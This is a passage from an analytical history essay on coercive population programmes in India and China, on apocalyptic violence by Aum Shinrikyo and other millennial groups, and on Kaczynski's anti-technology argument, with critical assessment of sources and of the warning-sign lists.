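The forecast failed mainly because food production grew much faster than Ehrlich expected. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how new varieties of wheat and rice, with irrigation and fertiliser, let Indian farmers grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. Birth rates also began to fall. Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the new crops, but argued that there had been less famine partly because people were having fewer children, as he had urged. After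 he died in March 2026, Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) objected to an obituary that called his predictions "premature", noting that famines killed 1.1 million people in the whole of the 2010s, out of a far larger world population. The word is also hard to defend because his forecast named the decade.

### India before the Emergency

Indian officials spoke of population as a war before Ehrlich's book came out. Asoka Mehta, the planning minister, called it "the enemy at the gate" and said that, as in all wars, "some will get hurt". In 1966 the government began paying for sterilisations and the fitting of intrauterine devices. Prakash notes that the number of people coming forward in Bihar jumped during the famine of 1966–67, when the poor needed the money. Foreign advisers had recommended such payments, and President Lyndon Johnson used American food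 aid to press Prime Minister Indira Gandhi on birth control.

In 1967 India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and called this "coercion in a good cause" (EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*). Three years later the Ford Foundation, an American charity with a large staff in Delhi, raised compulsory sterilisation again in a report to the government. The foundation admitted that such measures might seem harsh, but suggested that "the urgency of the problem may well warrant action along these lines".

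### Quotas

In June 1975 a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. She responded by having the president declare a state of emergency, which let her rule by decree, jail opponents and censor the press. Population had little to do with the decision, and her economic programme that summer did not mention family planning. It became a priority only when her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took it up.

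In April 1976 India's health minister, Karan Singh, announced a national population policy. Two years earlier he had told a world conference that development was the best contraceptive. Now he said that waiting for education and development was "not a practical solution" because "the time factor is so pressing" (text reproduced in NPTEL's *National Population Policy*). The central government did not make sterilisation compulsory, mainly because it had too few clinics and staff, but it left the states free to do so. It also tied 8% of its aid for state development plans to the states' family planning results.

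State governments passed the pressure on to officials and the public. Econlib's *India 1977* (2008) quotes the historian Matthew Connelly, who found that officials made sterilisation a condition for ration cards, irrigation water, electricity, medical care, pay rises and rickshaw licences. Senior civil servants, policemen and train conductors had quotas of people to bring in for sterilisation. Officials who missed theirs could lose their salary or their job, according to Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men*. About a quarter of the patients were women, so that headline is slightly wrong. *Male sterilization and violence* reports 6.2 million vasectomies, about four times the previous year's number.

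The official totals come from the Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the Emergency. India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives its figures by state:

| 1976–77 | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 |

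Officials near the capital, where Sanjay Gandhi had most influence, exceeded their targets by the widest margins. The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, or about one for every 6,000 operations during the two years, and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. In testimony quoted in The Luminary, a doctor said that civil officers chasing their quotas "habitually brushed aside objections raised by doctors". Nobody knows how many of the eight million would have chosen the operation freely. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether the records separated voluntary from forced cases, the ministry gave only the totals.

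Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* reports that police fired on people who resisted, killing more than a dozen in Old Delhi, where the government was also demolishing slums, and more than 50 in Muzaffarnagar.

### The lenders and the voters

The World Bank knew roughly what was going on. When McNamara visited India in November 1976, his staff told him in their notes (World Bank, *Travel briefs, India 01*, 1976) that "escalating pressures" on public employees and citizens "approach coercion", that some abuses were inevitably occurring, and that the authorities were threatening to deal severely with opposition. They nevertheless called the government's new interest in population "an encouraging sign", and wrote that India would "have blazed a new trail" if people went along with the programme.

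The same folder contains evidence that undermines the case for haste. McNamara's draft arrival statement described the grain supply as "very heartening" after a good harvest, and his staff noted signs that the birth rate had been falling faster over the previous two or three years. Sterilisations peaked when the danger of famine was receding, much as the Paris tribunal sped up after the French army had started winning.

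Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost badly. Malkin reported in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, written for *Time*, that sterilisation had contributed more to her defeat than any other issue. The following year, the number of sterilisations fell below a million, and politicians avoided the subject for a long time. No court tried the officials the commission had blamed. Gandhi returned to office in 1980, and the Supreme Court found that the special courts set up for the trials were not legally constituted.

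Fear of overpopulation explains why the government used its emergency powers for sterilisation, but Indian leaders held a weaker belief than Ehrlich's. Singh spoke of securing "the future of the nation", and *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, an article based on the commission's archive, argues that officials saw sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty. Many officials had been just as worried in 1967, when ministers could still reject compulsion and newspapers could report abuses. The Emergency removed those checks. The fear and the dictatorship seem to share the blame, since neither alone had produced anything on this scale.

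### A missile scientist's projections

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced China's one-child policy to a forecast by Song Jian, a missile expert who had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of controlling machines and other systems. Song was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser (UCI School of Social Sciences, *Of Population Projections and Projectiles*, 2010). Mao's government had suppressed the social sciences for two decades, so China had few demographers who could challenge Song. In *Missile Science, Population Science*, Greenhalgh shows that between 1978 and 1980 Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a Western group that had used computer models to warn of limits to growth.

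Song treated population like the path of a missile, which an engineer can calculate with equations and steer to a target by adjusting a control such as thrust. In a simple version of his model, the number of people aged 31 next year is the number aged 30 this year, minus those who die. The number of births in a year is *β* × Σ *h*(*a*)*w*(*a*), where *w*(*a*) is the number of women of age *a*, *h*(*a*) is the share of a woman's births that come at that age, and *β* is the average number of children per woman. Death rates and the timing of births change slowly, so *β* is the control. Song's group ran the model forward a century with different values of *β*. It projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women averaged three children, and fewer than 400 million if they averaged one. The group thought the ideal was between 650 and 700 million, and concluded that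 the country needed to move quickly to one child per couple.

The equations are standard demography. The problems were the inputs and the assumption that a government can set *β* as an engineer sets thrust. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time, and that Song "treated people like missiles". Rural parents needed children to work the land and to support them in old age, and many found a single child unthinkable. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Communist Party school, said so at the expert meetings on the policy, and proposed letting couples have two children, well spaced. Song instead persuaded the leaders that his solution was "the only way out", in Greenhalgh's summary. The argument from decisive stakes rules out milder policies in the same way.

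American reporters usually presented China's one-child policy as a product of communist repression. Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, argues that its core ideas came from Western science. Both accounts can be right, since the science supplied the one-child limit and the party had the means to enforce it. China's leaders were mainly concerned with national wealth. They wanted to keep the population to 1.2 billion in 2000 so that income per person could rise quickly, and a country that misses such a target can try again.

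In September 1980 the party's Central Committee published an open letter asking members to have only one child. It suggested that the problem of population growth would ease in about thirty years and the policy could then change. Enforcement was uneven until 1983, when Qian Xinzhong, the minister for family planning, ordered officials to fit intrauterine devices in women with one child, sterilise one partner in couples with two or more, and abort unauthorised pregnancies. Doctors performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions that year, according to Chinese health statistics. Neither figure separates forced operations from voluntary ones, but the sterilisations were more than double India's total for 1976–77. The United Nations gave Qian and Indira Gandhi its first Population Award that year.

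The campaign so angered people in the countryside that the party removed Qian and in 1984 began letting more rural couples have a second child, often only if the first was a girl. For decades afterward, local officials continued to force some women to have abortions. Because many parents wanted a son, the limit added to the abortion and neglect of girls, though boys came to outnumber girls at birth in South Korea and parts of India too.

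### Was force necessary?

Most of the fall in Chinese fertility happened before the one-child policy began. Women were having nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three in 1979. An earlier campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children had also put heavy pressure on couples, so this decline was not purely voluntary. Still, defenders of the stricter policy have to explain what it added.

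The economist Amartya Sen compared China with the southern Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in The New York Review of Books in 1994. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 2.8 to 2.0 births per woman in China, from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala, and from 3.5 to 2.2 in Tamil Nadu. Kerala, which had missed its sterilisation target during the Emergency, had unusually good schooling for girls and low infant mortality. In Thailand, where a voluntary programme made contraceptives easy to get, fertility fell from more than five births per woman in 1970 to about two in 1990.

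China also tested Liang's proposal in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province. From 1985, the government let couples there have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Over the next fifteen years, the county's population grew more slowly than the country's. One county is weak evidence, but Song's supporters expected a gentler rule to fail in places like Yicheng. When the government ended the one-child limit nationwide in 2016, births rose for a year and then fell again.

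Defenders of population programmes have a better case that population growth was a problem than that it justified force. India's population was growing by more than 2% a year in the early 1970s, while World Bank staff estimated that grain production was growing by only 1.6%. That gap could not have continued for long without imports or hunger. Voluntary programmes also helped close it. In the Matlab district of Bangladesh, health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in 1977, and two decades later fertility there was about 15% lower than in similar villages nearby.

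Chinese officials have said that birth control prevented 400 million births. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has defended numbers of that size as the combined effect of all the restrictions since 1970, but other demographers think most of those births would not have happened even without the restrictions. They disagree about how fast Chinese fertility would have fallen without them as people became richer and better educated, which nobody can observe.

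Defenders of coercion can reply that Kerala was exceptional, and poorer states with fewer schools did take decades to catch up. India's fertility reached two births per woman only around 2020, and the country now has more people than China, but it has fed them without the famines Ehrlich expected. Coercion may even have slowed the decline in fertility, because the sterilisation drive took staff away from the care of mothers and infants. Warwick objected to such cuts at the time in *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, since parents tend to have fewer children once they expect them to survive.

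## Aum Shinrikyo and why a few apocalyptic groups turn violent

Aum Shinrikyo was a private religious group, unlike the governments that ran the sterilisation campaigns in India and China. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, and on 20 March 1995 five of them released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. Eight years earlier, the group had hoped to prevent a nuclear war by training enough people in meditation. Many other groups have expected the world to end soon without hurting anyone, so scholars of religion have tried to work out why Aum and a handful of others turned violent.

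### From yoga to murder

Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who left another new religion in 1984 and started a yoga group with fifteen followers. He said he could levitate, and after a trip to India in 1986 he claimed to be the only person in Japan who had reached final enlightenment. His followers believed they could reach it too if they surrendered completely to him as their guru. Many were young graduates who found ordinary jobs unfulfilling, and they included physicists, chemists and doctors.

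In May 1987 Asahara predicted that a nuclear war would break out between 1999 and 2003, but he thought then that Aum could prevent it. According to the sociologist Walliss in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, Asahara's conditions were that Aum open a centre in every country and, by 1993, train 30,000 renunciants, people who gave up their families and property to live in its communes. If Aum succeeded, it would turn first Japan and then the world into a Buddhist paradise. This was very nearly the full belief in a decisive generation, because Asahara thought the fate of the world depended on what one small group did in six years. He was vague, though, about how long the result would last, and later spoke of a kingdom of a thousand years.

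The target was out of reach. By 1990 only 537 people had become renunciants, less than 2% of the number he had asked for.

Aum began killing while it was still trying to save the world. It put members through harsh exercises to purify them, and in 1988 one member, Terayuki Majima, died after others forced him into ice-cold water. The leaders hid his death because Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion. Another member, Shuji Taguchi, knew about the death and wanted to leave. In February 1989, followers strangled him on Asahara's instructions.

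Asahara justified such killings with a doctrine he called *poa*, a term he took from Tibetan Buddhism and, according to Wessinger, misused. He taught that people who rejected the guru were building up bad karma and would go to hell in their next life. He claimed that an enlightened master could see this and, by ordering their deaths, spare them this fate and send them to a higher world. Asahara admitted that from an ordinary human viewpoint "this is murder", but said it benefited both the victim and the killer.

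People who justify extreme means by decisive stakes accept that those means hurt people, but think the stakes outweigh the harm. Asahara taught that there was no harm to outweigh, so a killing did not have to be urgent or even useful. He also taught that only he could see a person's karma, so nobody else in Aum could say that he had chosen the wrong victim.

In November 1989 Aum members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and their 14-month-old son. The group was selling vials of Asahara's blood for followers to drink, and said that Kyoto University had found unique DNA in it. Sakamoto had discovered that the university had done no such test, and he was about to say so publicly. Investigators found an Aum badge in the family's flat, but Aum said someone had planted it. The police did not find the bodies until a member confessed in 1995.

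In February 1990 Asahara and 24 other members ran for the lower house of parliament, hoping to warn the public about the disaster they expected. Supporters stood outside stations in papier-mâché masks of his face, singing his name. He had predicted that he would finish first, but he got 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. After the press mocked him for weeks, he told his followers that Aum would stop trying to save everybody and save only its own members. Its scientists secretly began work on chemical and biological weapons.

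Aum's members had murdered four people before polling day, so the election defeat cannot explain why the group began to kill. But it does seem to have made them willing to harm a wider range of people. Until then they had killed people who threatened to expose them, but the new weapons could kill thousands of strangers.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

During the early 1990s Asahara brought the date of the final war forward from 1999 to 1997, and then to 1995. Wessinger thinks he did this partly to attract recruits and keep members committed. But he claimed to be a Buddha who could not make a false prediction, so the catastrophe had to arrive on time, and she argues that his scientists developed the weapons partly to make sure it did. One of them, the heart surgeon Ikuo Hayashi, later testified, "We thought we could serve the world through our work for Asahara."

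On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, a town in central Japan, targeting three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Seven people died and about 600 fell ill. The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local salesman who had raised the alarm and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. She died in 2008, bringing the death toll to eight.

Two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, fumes from Aum's headquarters near Mount Fuji made neighbours ill, and they saw members running about in gas masks. Aum refused to let firemen and police in. Japanese police rarely looked closely at religious organisations, and a newspaper was the first to publicly link the fumes to the attack, on 1 January 1995. In late February, members kidnapped a businessman who was hiding his sister, a defector who had given Aum about $600,000. He died while they were interrogating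 him with drugs.

By the middle of March the police were preparing a large raid, and journalists knew about it. Aum's leaders probably did too, because the group had members in the armed forces. On the morning of 20 March, Aum members released sarin on five trains that were due to meet at Kasumigaseki, the station nearest the headquarters of the National Police Agency. The gas killed twelve people and injured more than 5,000. Two more people have since died of its effects, the second in 2020. The leaders may have hoped to stop the raid, but two days later about 3,500 police and soldiers searched Aum's centres. In May officers found Asahara in a hidden cubicle with more than $100,000 in cash.

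In 2004 a Tokyo court sentenced Asahara to death for crimes that killed 27 people. Twelve of his followers also received death sentences, and the government hanged all thirteen in July 2018. Hayashi, who released the gas on one of the trains, got life imprisonment because he confessed early and helped investigators.

Most of Aum's motives for violence were ordinary. It killed Taguchi and Sakamoto to keep secrets, attacked Matsumoto to influence a lawsuit, and attacked Tokyo to hold off the police. Criminal gangs kill for similar reasons, but they don't usually develop weapons of mass destruction, and few could persuade a heart surgeon to use them, as Aum did. The prophecies gave Aum's scientists a reason to start work on these weapons years before anyone was planning a raid, so the belief explains the scale of the attacks better than their timing. By the time of the attacks, the belief had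 also changed from that of 1987. Aum had given up on preventing the war it predicted and was preparing to take over what was left.

### Assaulted, fragile and revolutionary groups

Wessinger sorts violent millennial groups by who started the violence and why. She assumes that every such group has an "ultimate concern", a goal that matters most to its members, sometimes more than their own lives.

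An assaulted group is one that outsiders attack because they think it is dangerous. Her example is the Branch Davidians. The federal agents who raided their home near Waco, Texas, in February 1993 had warrants to arrest the leader, David Koresh, and to search for illegal weapons. Four agents and six Davidians died. During the 51-day siege that followed, negotiators persuaded 35 people to come out, but whenever adults left, an FBI tactical team punished those still inside, for example by cutting off their electricity or blasting noise at the building. In mid-April Koresh promised to surrender once he had written down his interpretation of the seven seals in the Book of Revelation. He had finished only the part on the first seal when the FBI sent in tanks and tear gas on 19 April. Seventy-six people died, most of them in the fire that followed. A survivor carried out the finished part on a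 disk.

A fragile group starts the violence itself, because internal trouble and outside pressure threaten its goal. Peoples Temple was an American church whose members had moved to Jonestown, a commune in the jungle of Guyana, to build a society free of racism. By 1978 the commune was struggling for money, important members had left, and the leader, Jim Jones, was badly addicted to drugs. In November Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and as he was leaving with some defectors, members shot him and four others dead. The same day more than 900 people in Jonestown died by poison, including over 200 children whom the adults murdered. The members wanted above all to keep their community together, and Wessinger thinks those who took the poison willingly preferred dying together to seeing it break up.

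A revolutionary group believes it must overthrow the existing order by force. Aum had such plans, and around the time of the Matsumoto attack about a hundred of its leaders met in a Tokyo restaurant to form a government, with Asahara as "sacred emperor" and ministers whose average age was 32. Yet Wessinger classes Aum at the time of its crimes as fragile rather than revolutionary, because even its attacks on the public were meant to protect the group and its guru's reputation for infallibility.

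The types overlap, and a group can move from one to another as events change. The Davidians may have done so within minutes. In 2024 Wessinger wrote that after a tank had gassed the room where mothers and young children were sheltering, Koresh may have decided that this was the baptism by fire an earlier leader had foretold. The first flames appeared eighteen minutes later. On this reading, an assaulted group became a fragile one and brought about its own death. A government inquiry concluded in 2000 that Davidians started the fires, but what Koresh was thinking is harder to establish.

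The types help explain violence after it has happened, mainly because investigators who use them have to consider what the authorities did as well as what the group believed. They are less useful beforehand, because a group that police have correctly identified as assaulted may no longer fit that type a few hours later.

### Enemies outside and trouble at the top

Scholars disagree about whether outsiders or the group's own leaders do more to cause the violence. The sociologist John Hall stresses the conflict between a group and its opponents, who may include relatives, former members, journalists and officials. When opponents treat the group as a dangerous cult, its members see persecution that confirms their prophecies. Each side then gradually escalates in response to the other. Hall (2001), in *Religion and Violence*, points out that repression can win a movement sympathy and recruits,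 and that it may target groups that have not been violent. In 1844 a mob in Illinois broke into a jail and killed Joseph Smith, the founder of the Mormons.

This account fits Waco well but Aum badly. Majima and Taguchi were dead before the families' complaints held up Aum's application for legal status in April 1989, and before newspapers began investigating the group that autumn. The opposition was largely a response to what Aum was doing, and it was tiny compared with Aum's own violence. Aum did feel persecuted, but Wessinger cites the scholar Ian Reader, who explains that its leaders were so sensitive to criticism because they had deaths to hide. Pressure from the authorities did affect the date of the Tokyo attack. Hall himself does not explain Aum by persecution alone. He describes it as a "warring sect" whose inner circle saw themselves as fighters in the final battle, while ordinary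 members thought they were only learning to survive it.

Walliss argues that outside opposition is neither necessary nor enough to make a group violent, and that crises of a leader's authority usually matter more. A leader who claims special powers has to keep demonstrating them, and he can lose authority if the public rejects him, someone exposes him as a fraud, or he falls ill despite claiming he can heal. All three happened to Asahara. Voters humiliated him, Sakamoto caught him lying about his blood, and by 1994 followers noticed that he often seemed unwell. Walliss doesn't think such crises are normally enough on their own either, but he makes exceptions for Heaven's Gate and for a Ugandan movement whose leaders had predicted the end of the world for 1992, 1995 and 1999. When the last date passed, members of the Ugandan movement began asking for their money back, and in early 2000 about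 780 people died in what seem to have been murders and suicides arranged by the leaders.

Walliss's explanation fits Aum's early murders better than Hall's does, especially the murder of Sakamoto. But Walliss looked only at groups that ended in mass death. Every leader gets old or ill, and failed prophecies are common, so the crises he identifies must also occur in many groups that stay peaceful. Finding out how dangerous these crises are would require studying those groups too.

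### A failed prophecy in Texas

One such group was Chen Tao ("True Way"), about 150 people from Taiwan who had settled in Garland, a suburb of Dallas. Their leader, Hon-Ming Chen, announced that God would appear on Channel 18 on televisions worldwide just after midnight on 25 March 1998. He said that six days later God would arrive in person at his house, looking exactly like him, and shake hands with everyone at the same time. He also predicted that a nuclear war would begin in East Asia in 1999 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Chen said that if he was wrong, his followers could stone or crucify him.

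Reporters came to Garland expecting a repeat of the Heaven's Gate suicides a year earlier. Wessinger listed ten features of the group that worried her, including Chen's teaching that devils possessed at least 85% of people in East Asia and the fact that he had staked his life on an impossible prediction. She listed only three that reassured her. Members answered questions openly, their book condemned suicide, and it did not mention the television broadcast. She wondered whether Chen had added the broadcast to give himself a way out.

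When God did not appear on Channel 18, Chen told reporters to treat his other prediction as nonsense. On 31 March he told the crowd outside his house that God had come after all, since everyone there was God, and that they could shake their own left hands with their right. He offered himself for stoning, but his followers declined. Within weeks about half of them had returned to Taiwan because of visa problems, while the rest moved with Chen to New York State to wait for the flying saucers.

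On Walliss's account, the failure of Chen's authority in front of the world's press should have been dangerous, but he was willing to reinterpret his prophecy and his followers let him. The police also behaved sensibly. They consulted Lonnie Kliever, a religious studies professor in Dallas, gave him access to the group, and did little more than control the crowds. It may also have mattered that Chen's followers had no duty to bring about the rescue or prevent the war, so they could be disappointed without having failed to save anyone. Aum, by contrast, had first set itself an impossible task and then predicted a war that its scientists could try to start.

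### Eighty-one days in Montana

The Montana Freemen were more obviously dangerous. They were an armed group on a remote ranch who believed that the federal government was satanic and that white Christians were the true Israelites. They hoped a battle with the authorities would set off a second American revolution, and Wessinger considers them a revolutionary group. Some of them faced arrest, and in the spring of 1996, three years after Waco, FBI agents surrounded the ranch.

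This time the agents consulted scholars of religion, including Wessinger. She says the scholars advised them to keep the siege quiet, to use mediators who understood the Freemen's beliefs, and to offer terms that would let the Freemen come out without giving up their cause. One of the scholars, Phillip Arnold, spent four days with the negotiators, and a couple then left the ranch with two young girls. The remaining Freemen came out after 81 days of siege, and nobody died. The terms let them carry on their struggle in the federal courts, so in their own eyes they had not surrendered.

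The comparison with Waco supports negotiation, but less strongly than it may seem. Unlike the Branch Davidians, the Freemen had not just fought a gun battle with federal agents, and they had no prophet whose word bound everyone. The FBI also cut off their electricity, which Wessinger accepts may have helped, and she is judging the success of advice she helped to give. Still, the FBI gave up little except time, and the Freemen went into custody as it wanted.

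### How rare violence is

Nobody has a reliable count of groups that expect the end of the world, but scholars who study them agree that very few become violent. In the Religious Studies Project's 2017 panel discussion *Millennialism and Violence?*, the sociologist Eileen Barker said that when such groups kill, they nearly always kill their own members or people they know. Aum was one of very few to attack strangers. Some groups are strict pacifists. Jehovah's Witnesses, who have long expected the end to come soon, died in Nazi camps because they refused to obey the state.

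*Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), which the Canadian Security Intelligence Service wrote in December 1999, gives a rough estimate that there may be 1,200 active "cults" in the world and that about 400 of them expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. Walliss lists six marginal apocalyptic groups that were involved in mass deaths or mass attacks between 1978 and 2000, which would be 1.5% of 400. Only one of the six, the Ugandan movement, came to its violent end around 2000, which would be one in 400.

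These percentages are crude. The Canadian report does not explain where its figures come from. It also counts groups at a single moment, while Walliss's six are spread over 22 years in which many other groups formed and dissolved, so the true share is probably lower. On the other hand, his list leaves out groups that beat or killed only one or two people, and a secretive group can hide such crimes for years, as Aum did.

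### Warning signs and how far to trust them

From her case studies Wessinger drew up thirteen signs that make her worry about a group:

1. It expects a catastrophe, believes in reincarnation and feels persecuted.
2. Its members feel rejected by society and think their true home is not on Earth.
3. They explain their troubles by conspiracies.
4. They divide the world into good and evil and regard outsiders as less than human.
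5. Their beliefs lead them to expect conflict, or even to seek it.
6. They resist investigation and withdraw to a refuge, or fight their critics aggressively.
7. They can reach salvation only through the leader.
8. The leader sets impossible goals.
9. The group gives up on winning converts and tries to save only its own members.
10. Along with other signs on the list, leaving would cost members their livelihood, friends and identity.
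11. The leader gives members new identities and rearranges their families and marriages.
12. The group is isolated, and the leader controls what members hear about the outside world.
13. Small acts of violence become routine and grow worse.

Only four signs reassure her. No opponents are attacking the group. It answers questions and co-operates with investigators. Its members try to be good neighbours and take part in the wider community. It still seeks converts, without preaching revolution or hatred.

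Wessinger says Aum showed every warning sign on her list except the belief that its members' true home was on another world. That is weak evidence for the list, because she based it partly on Aum. Several signs also overlap, so a group that has one will tend to have others. Chen Tao was a fairer test, because she listed the group's worrying and reassuring features before anyone knew what would happen. The worrying features outnumbered the reassuring ones by ten to three, and nothing violent happened. She had not predicted violence, and she warns that even a group with many of the signs may never be violent. But this means no outcome could have contradicted her list, so it has not passed a test.

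The Canadian Security Intelligence Service offered a shorter list of signs: more illegal activity, a public humiliation, a move to the countryside, more violent language, and a struggle over the leadership. Aum fits this list too, but a move to the countryside is weak evidence of danger, since most monasteries would also meet that criterion. To test either list properly, researchers would have to record the signs in many groups, most of them peaceful, and then wait to see which became violent. Neither Wessinger's book nor the Canadian report does this.

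Even a good list would produce many false alarms, because so few groups become violent. Suppose that 6 groups in 400 will become violent, and that a list flags 90% of those and 10% of the peaceful ones. It would flag about 45 groups, only about five of them dangerous. These error rates are invented, and a real list would probably do worse. If the police raided all 45 groups, they would raid about 40 peaceful communities, some of which might well fight back.

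A list like this is more useful for deciding which groups to visit and talk with respectfully than for deciding which to raid. The police also had better evidence against Aum than its theology, starting with the badge found in Sakamoto's flat.

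## Anti-technology attacks, from the Unabomber to AI companies

Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and its own laboratories, Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, worked alone in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, the Unabomber, as the FBI called him, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs. He explained why he wanted to bring down modern technology in a 35,000-word essay that radicals still read. He also kept private journals for decades, so historians can compare his public and private reasons. Small groups in Latin America and Europe have since claimed similar attacks, and in April 2026 a man allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. These attacks have killed far fewer people than any government in the earlier cases.

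### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski (1995) argued in *Industrial Society and Its Future* that people need goals that take real effort, and that most also need to pursue those goals in their own way. He called this "the power process". People in primitive societies met the need by getting food and shelter. Industry has made survival easy, so people turn to hobbies, sport or scientific research, which he considered poor substitutes. He blamed this for much of the depression and anxiety in rich countries.

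He defined freedom as a person or small group having control over the life-and-death matters of their own existence, such as food and defence. He argued that an industrial society cannot allow this because it needs millions of people to follow rules made by distant officials. He thought reform could not help because nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing. He also rejected compromise, comparing technology to a strong man who demands a piece of his neighbour's land, settles for half of it, and comes back with new demands until he owns everything.

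Kaczynski's deadline came from his theory of how societies fail. He argued that in the past, when a society pushed people too hard, they rebelled, broke down or had fewer children, and the society collapsed or gave way to another. Drugs, propaganda, surveillance and genetic engineering might now remove this limit by altering people to suit the system. He thought crime, depression and environmental damage already threatened industrial society, which would have to gain control over human behaviour quickly or break down. He expected this to be settled in "40 to 100 years". If the system survived, nothing would stop it from gaining "complete control over everything on Earth", and genetic engineering would probably change humans beyond recognition within a few centuries. If it broke down, humanity would get a new chance, as long as nobody rebuilt the factories.

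He therefore wanted revolutionaries to increase the stresses on society and spread an ideology that would lead people to smash what was left of the system when it weakened. He thought a revolution would be easier to achieve than a lasting restriction on a technology such as genetic engineering, because people will sacrifice more to create a new world than to impose a single rule. He admitted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, since the world could not feed its population without advanced technology. But he argued that revolutionaries could overthrow the system only if it was already in serious trouble, in which case it might well collapse anyway, and a later collapse would be worse. He also thought that freedom and dignity mattered more than a long life, and doubted that keeping the system would cause less suffering than ending it.

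Kaczynski's view was close to the full belief in a decisive generation. He thought that the whole human race was at stake, that the loss of freedom would be permanent, and that those who hated the system had to act within decades. But his deadline was much looser than Robespierre's or Stalin's, and he thought revolutionaries could succeed only if the system's own problems had already weakened it.

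The essay also considers what would happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. Kaczynski thought people would let the machines make more and more decisions, because the results would be better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not predict that the machines would seize power. If a small elite kept control of the machines, it would no longer need anyone else's work and might kill the rest of humanity or let it die out. He expected people to lose their freedom even if nobody managed to build such machines.

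### Problems with the argument

Kaczynski argued that nobody can predict the results of a change large enough to alter a whole society, and that revolutions never turn out as planned. He used this argument against reformers, but it applies equally to his own proposal to destroy industry. He answered that he had no new society in mind and only wanted to destroy the existing one. Yet he expected small communities to become more independent, because large organisations could not control them without modern communications. The Taiping controlled daily life in Nanjing without the telegraph or railways, separating husbands from wives and making everyone attend worship.

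Kaczynski's claim that an early collapse would save lives depends on how likely a later collapse is. If industrial society could have recovered, the revolution would have caused the deaths in the collapse. He thought the system might survive, so he needed another reason to prefer its collapse.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that Kaczynski considered any bombed-out world, however much suffering it took to reach, ethically better than any future technological civilisation. On this reading, Kaczynski did not have to believe that the revolution would succeed. If an industrial future has no value, even a very small chance of escaping it can seem to justify any number of deaths, and evidence about whether violence works hardly matters. Kaczynski did not propose to consult the people who would have starved or died without medicine, most of whom would surely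 have disagreed with him about the value of their lives.

### Why he killed

Kaczynski wrote in the essay that the mass media would drown out anything an ordinary person published, so to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". He wrote as "we" and signed himself FC, for Freedom Club, a group of which he was the only member. In June 1995 he sent the text to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. According to the *Post*'s introductory note, he threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of the papers printed the essay. The attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended publication, and the essay appeared on 19 September. Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas and the style and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

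The bombs did win him readers, but he gave this explanation at the end of a seventeen-year campaign. In April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he had written in his journal that his motive was "simply personal revenge" and that he did not expect to accomplish anything by it. The prosecutors quoted this to argue that his ideology was a cover for hatred. Fleming (2024) disagrees in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, after going through the papers that the FBI took from the cabin. In the same entry, Kaczynski says that he wants revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" because it threatens freedom, so his revenge was political as well as personal.

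Kaczynski's lawyers argued, against his strong objections, that he was seriously mentally ill, and a psychiatrist for the defence provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. Fleming accepts that Kaczynski was ill to some degree, since he sought help several times for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but finds little evidence of delusions. He concludes that Kaczynski's psychology may help explain why he became violent, while his ideas explain why he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he had personal grudges against.

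The journal entry makes it unlikely that Kaczynski started bombing because he believed the stakes were decisive. People who kill for that reason think it will help, and he had written that it would not. The belief may have become more important later, when he wanted to turn his revenge into a movement. It certainly matters more for his readers, who know him mainly through the essay.

### Environmentalists who stopped at sabotage

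Fleming found that Kaczynski took very little from environmentalist writers, although commentators often call him an environmentalist, partly because he praised "wild nature". His criticism of technology came mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and his idea of the power process from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. He had not heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmental group in the United States, until about 1987, when he had been sending bombs for almost a decade. He would have opposed technology even if it had solved every environmental problem.

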